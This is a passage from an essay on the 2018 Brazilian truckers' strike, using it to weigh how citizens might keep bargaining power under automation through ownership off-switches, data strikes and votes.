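| 24 May | Cities ran fewer buses; hospitals reported the first shortages | The government offered to drop a fuel tax and subsidize the discount for 30 days |
| 25 May | Airports cancelled flights; universities suspended classes; some hospitals postponed surgery | President Michel Temer ordered security forces to clear the roads |
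| 26–27 May | Roadblocks continued | Temer offered 0.46 reais off a litre of diesel for 60 days, then monthly price changes; minimum freight rates; and lower tolls |
| 29–31 May | Supermarkets in 22 state capitals lacked food | The Supreme Court fined 96 haulage firms 141 million reais |

The strike also hit farms and factories. Millions of chickens and pigs starved because feed could not reach them, according to the Latin America Bureau, and farmers poured milk away. Fastmarkets' *BRAZIL HAULAGE STRIKE WRAP* (2018) gives a preliminary count of 11 blast furnaces, 10 steel mills and 15 rolling mills affected. The government put the country's total losses at 75 billion reais. Argus Media reported that the government expected its final offer to cost about 10 billion by the end of the year, so giving in was much cheaper than letting the strike continue.

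The truckers organized largely through WhatsApp, which one driver told Truthout was "practically the driving force behind the strike". This made the strike hard to end. The government reached a deal with several associations on 24 May, then discovered that they did not speak for all the drivers. Pereira (2018) interviewed the head of one truckers' union, who had led it for over 20 years. When he recommended the government's offer, none of the 15 roadblocks under its banner would disperse. Because the strike had no leader, there was nobody the government could buy off or who could promise that the drivers would return to work.

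Ministers called the stoppage a lockout, meaning that employers had shut down their own businesses to put pressure on the government. Drivers resented the label, according to an interviewee in Brasil de Fato, who nonetheless accepted that haulage firms wanted cheaper fuel and had sent their own associations to negotiate. Both views contain some truth. *The ambiguity of working class interests* describes a recurring alliance in which owner-drivers supply most of the people, while haulage firms suspend their own deliveries, give money and dominate the talks. Both groups want cheap diesel and high freight rates, but they are less united on minimum rates, since some firms hire owner-drivers and would have to pay them more.

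### What the truckers kept

The diesel discount was temporary. The minimum freight rates remained in law, but enforcement was patchy, and in early 2020 employers got the Supreme Court to block fines for paying less than the minimum. Truckers tried more than ten times to repeat the stoppage, with little success. In February 2021 they managed only a few roadblocks in four states, because their unions disagreed about whether to oppose President Jair Bolsonaro. A stoppage that July reached 15 states but began to fade within days. One union leader told Brasil de Fato that haulage firms had broken it by making their employed drivers work.

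A stronger law came only in August 2026. Truckers now need an official code before each trip, and the regulator won't issue one if the pay is below the minimum, according to Automotive Business' *Lei endurece fiscalização do frete mínimo para caminhoneiros* (2026). Previously, firms had to produce the code only at the end of a trip, which made it easy to underpay. The minimum also rises or falls automatically when fuel prices change by 5% or more.

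Threats to stop work may have helped the bill pass. It had stalled in June under pressure from farming and industry, and truckers announced a stoppage at the ports the day before the Senate passed it. But the temporary decree behind the bill was about to expire, which gave senators another reason to hurry. They removed a minimum wage of 5,000 reais a month for long-distance drivers before passing the bill (Senado Notícias' *Após acordo, Senado aprova MP do frete sem o piso salarial* (2026)).

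### Owning a truck and driving it

Many of the owners' claims to their trucks were insecure. They typically buy them in instalments. They can't contract directly with the businesses whose goods they carry, so they go through intermediaries who take 20% to 40% of the freight price. The economists Filgueiras and Krein (2018) argue that calling such drivers "self-employed" is one of the ways firms manage them.

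The truckers' leverage in 2018 seems to have come mostly from being needed to drive. Military leaders said they could help clear the highways but could not force the drivers back to work, according to Soybean & Corn Advisor (2018), a farming newsletter. Soldiers could tow the trucks, but they could hardly have found several hundred thousand other people able to drive them.

Owning their trucks did give drivers some bargaining power, because nobody could dismiss them for stopping or hand their trucks to replacements, and the trucks made good barricades. But the July 2021 stoppage suggests that owner-drivers achieve little by withholding their trucks while firms' trucks keep running.

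Self-driving trucks would remove the part of this leverage that came from driving. An owner could still refuse to send her truck out, but a government that seized it would no longer need a driver, only working software, which the manufacturer could probably supply. The strength of her threat would then depend entirely on her control over the truck.

### A switch for every citizen

In their most extreme ownership proposal, Trammell and Ho consider how to strengthen that control. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment or buildings, fitted with a device that let her direct, shut down or even destroy them. People could then switch off some of the economy's capital, much as strikers now withhold their labour.

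They do not recommend building this. They admit it may sound cartoonish and warn of "immense risks" in putting destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure. They describe it to show what secure control of capital would look like in its most extreme form. They add that such control won't appear by default or for free, and that a state could probably install the switches more cheaply or quickly than millions of small shareholders could by asking for them.

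A simple measure shows how much such a threat could achieve:

output lost = share owned × fraction of owners who join × part that others cannot replace

Suppose ordinary citizens own 30% of the machines, they shut down half of them, and other producers can't replace 40% of what the idle machines would have made. Output falls by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%.

| Situation | Share owned | Owners who join | Part others can't replace | Output lost |
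|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 50% | 40% | 6% |
| Few citizens join | 30% | 5% | 40% | 0.6% |
| Large owners have many spare machines | 30% | 50% | 5% | 0.75% |
| Half of all owners join, large and small | 100% | 50% | 90% | 45% |

The last row helps explain why the haulage firms mattered so much in Brazil. When they stopped too, more trucks stood idle and fewer were left to fill in.

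The measure leaves out knock-on effects, which can be very large. Trucking makes up a small part of Brazil's economy, but when truckers went on strike, airports had no fuel and chickens had no feed. Shutting down machines that make garden furniture could never do comparable damage, however many owners joined.

It also leaves out what the shutdown costs the people who take part. In the starting case, citizens switch off machines that make 15% of total output, and other producers make up 9 of those 15 percentage points. Total output therefore falls by 6%, but the citizens lose the earnings from the full 15%, and the large owners who fill the gap earn more.

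The 40% also wouldn't stay at 40% for long. If machines could build more machines, and the stock could double in a year, the 85% still running could grow back to the original total in about twelve weeks, so the owners withholding their machines would have to win quickly.

### Why a shutdown might fail

A citizen who switches off her machine bears the full loss herself, but everyone shares the gains. Suppose ten million people each earn $500 a month from a machine, and a month's shutdown would permanently raise that by $20 a month. Each owner would recover the lost $500 in 25 months. But any one owner would do better to leave her machine running, because one machine barely affects the outcome and she gets the extra $20 either way, so nobody will join if everyone reasons this way.

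American truckers show how hard this is to overcome. Owner-drivers often discuss a nationwide stoppage online, but FreightWaves' *Owner-operators shut down Brazil’s highways* reported in 2018 that a general strike had never happened, although independent truckers did hold large shutdowns in the 1970s. Brazil's truckers overcame the problem partly by force. Roadblocks stopped drivers who wanted to keep working, and a protester killed a man who had left a roadblock.

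Citizens could try a gentler method, with switches that do nothing until, say, 60% of owners have voted for a shutdown, and then turn off everybody's machines at once. The vote would bind every owner, much as a union contract covers every worker in a plant, so no one could profit by staying out of the shutdown. But a government or a large owner could pressure whoever counted the votes and sent the signal.

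The state could also fine people who took part or seize their machines. In 2018 the authorities threatened individual truckers with fines of 10,000 reais a day, which few households could have paid for long. A physical switch has an advantage over a share because it can work without a court, but only if the owner controls it. A manufacturer that can update the machine's software may be able to override the switch, and the government can order the manufacturer to do so. A self-destruct device would make seizure pointless, but its owner could use it only once and would have nothing left.

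Millions of switches would also give criminals and hostile governments many ways to stop the economy. Stealing the codes to a tenth of them might be enough to cause a blackout. This danger is hard to remove by design, because a threat to stop machines works best when others can't replace what the machines supply, which is often the case with electricity, water and medicine. One Brazilian truckers' association said early in the strike that it would let medicine and livestock through for a few days, and another later asked its members to let supplies for hospitals and schools pass. Citizens' switches could likewise exempt essential services, or slow machines down instead of stopping them, but each of these limits would weaken the threat.

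Owners might also use a shutdown against other citizens. Truckers blocked Brazil's roads again in 2022, after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat Bolsonaro in the presidential election (Jornal de Brasília's *Congresso aprova MP do Frete e estabelece planilha de preço mínimo* (2026)). Congress tried to cancel their fines in the 2026 freight law, but Lula vetoed that part (Senado Notícias' *Sancionada lei que amplia fiscalização do piso do frete* (2026)). Anyone who hopes that off-switches would protect democracy has to account for the risk that a minority could use them to try to overturn a vote.

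Public sympathy may matter as much as the output lost. In one poll, 87% of Brazilians supported the 2018 truckers' strike despite the shortages. Pakistan's solar owners saved their contracts by protesting, without switching anything off. In Bitcoin's 2017 dispute, node owners threatened to refuse miners' coins, a threat that depended on the owners' purchasing power rather than their computers. In all three cases, other people needed the owners as drivers, voters or customers.

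### Withholding data

People may already own the text, pictures and records that AI companies need to train their models. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users let trusted organizations bargain over this data for them. The organizations would negotiate payment, limits on how companies may use the data, and reports on that use.

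They start from an old problem in economics. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, even if it was expensive to produce. They expect AI to worsen this by making it easier to extract what is valuable from anything published. A large group that controlled access to the information could keep the price up.

A data strike has some of the same weaknesses as an off-switch. If half of the world's cookery writers withheld their recipes, AI companies could train on the other half, who would benefit from any deal without giving anything up. Competition law is another obstacle, since independent producers who agree on terms may be forming an illegal cartel. Vincent and his co-authors want regulators to say clearly when such groups are allowed. Writers also can't take back what a model has already learned, so they can withhold only new work. A newspaper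 or a laboratory, which produces new facts every day, therefore has more leverage than a retired novelist.

There is little evidence on how data strikes work in practice. In 2019 Vincent and two other researchers simulated strikes against systems that recommend films, and concluded that they could be effective. A small real attempt in May 2024 went badly. Some users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, deleted or defaced their answers because the site had agreed to supply its content to OpenAI. The company controlled the copies, so it could restore the answers, and it suspended some of the users.

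### Does democracy need useful citizens?

All these forms of withholding matter less if people can rely on their votes. Whether those votes are reliable depends partly on why governments gave ordinary people political rights.

Many writers think ordinary people gained bargaining power largely because they were useful. Industrial employers needed workers who could read, and factories brought those workers together in cities, where they could organize strikes. Governments also needed their taxes and, in wartime, their service as soldiers. By the same reasoning, Drago and Laine expect governments to lose interest in people they no longer need.

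In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson tried to explain, with a related theory about revolt, why European elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. In their model, the poor can credibly threaten revolution only at certain times, such as during a slump. The elite can promise to share more of its wealth, but everyone knows it will break its promise when the danger passes. Giving people the vote makes the promise believable, because voters can enforce it later.

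Suppose the poor get 20 a year in quiet times, the elite can afford to pay them 60 in a year when they threaten revolt, and a revolution would leave them with 40 a year for good, since fighting destroys part of the economy. If they can threaten revolt in two years out of three, the elite's payments average about 47. That is better than a revolution, so the elite can keep power by paying. If they can threaten revolt only one year in ten, the payments average 24, and they would do better to revolt while they have the chance. The elite then has to offer something lasting, such as the vote. (This leaves out the greater weight that people give to money they receive sooner.)

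In this model, people's leverage comes from their ability to revolt rather than from their work. Unemployed people can still revolt, and human soldiers can refuse to shoot at them. But an army and police force of robots could make revolt hopeless. The poor would then expect much less than 20 from a revolution, and the elite would not need to offer them money or votes. So automating armies and police may threaten democracy more than automating ordinary jobs.

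The model explains why people gained the vote, but not whether they would lose it. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson also considered coups, which become more likely when the elite has more to gain and less to lose. Automation could plausibly have both effects. If nearly all income went to owners of capital, voters might tax them heavily, giving them more to gain from a coup. A coup that relied on machines would also need fewer people to cooperate.

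Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries already support many people whose work employers don't value highly, including disabled and destitute people as well as the old. They see no law of nature that stops this support from continuing indefinitely, and it doesn't have to depend on the recipients' leverage. Rich citizens' taxes fund the courts and tax collectors who make other rich citizens pay. The system can sustain itself as long as each rich citizen expects to be punished for cheating.

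India also complicates the view that rights follow usefulness. Its 1950 constitution gave every adult the vote when most Indians were poor farmers and very few paid income tax. But the independence movement had already shown that Indians could make the country hard to govern by refusing to cooperate, so the example doesn't cleanly separate usefulness from leverage.

Disabled people are probably stronger evidence than pensioners, since some have never been able to work and they can't outvote everyone else. But they have relatives who work and vote, and most people know they could become disabled themselves. Their treatment has depended heavily on their kind of government. Nazi Germany murdered well over 100,000 disabled people, and its propaganda presented them as a burden on productive people.

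So existing transfers are good evidence that useful people will support others who are not, but no country has yet tested what happens when hardly any voter is useful. Trammell and Ho concede that an arrangement among the wealthy could break down after a shock or a renegotiation. They also expect that at some point fewer ways of sharing control will be politically possible, even as technology creates new ones. If they are right, people should settle who controls automated armies and police while governments still need human soldiers and a strike can still empty the shops.
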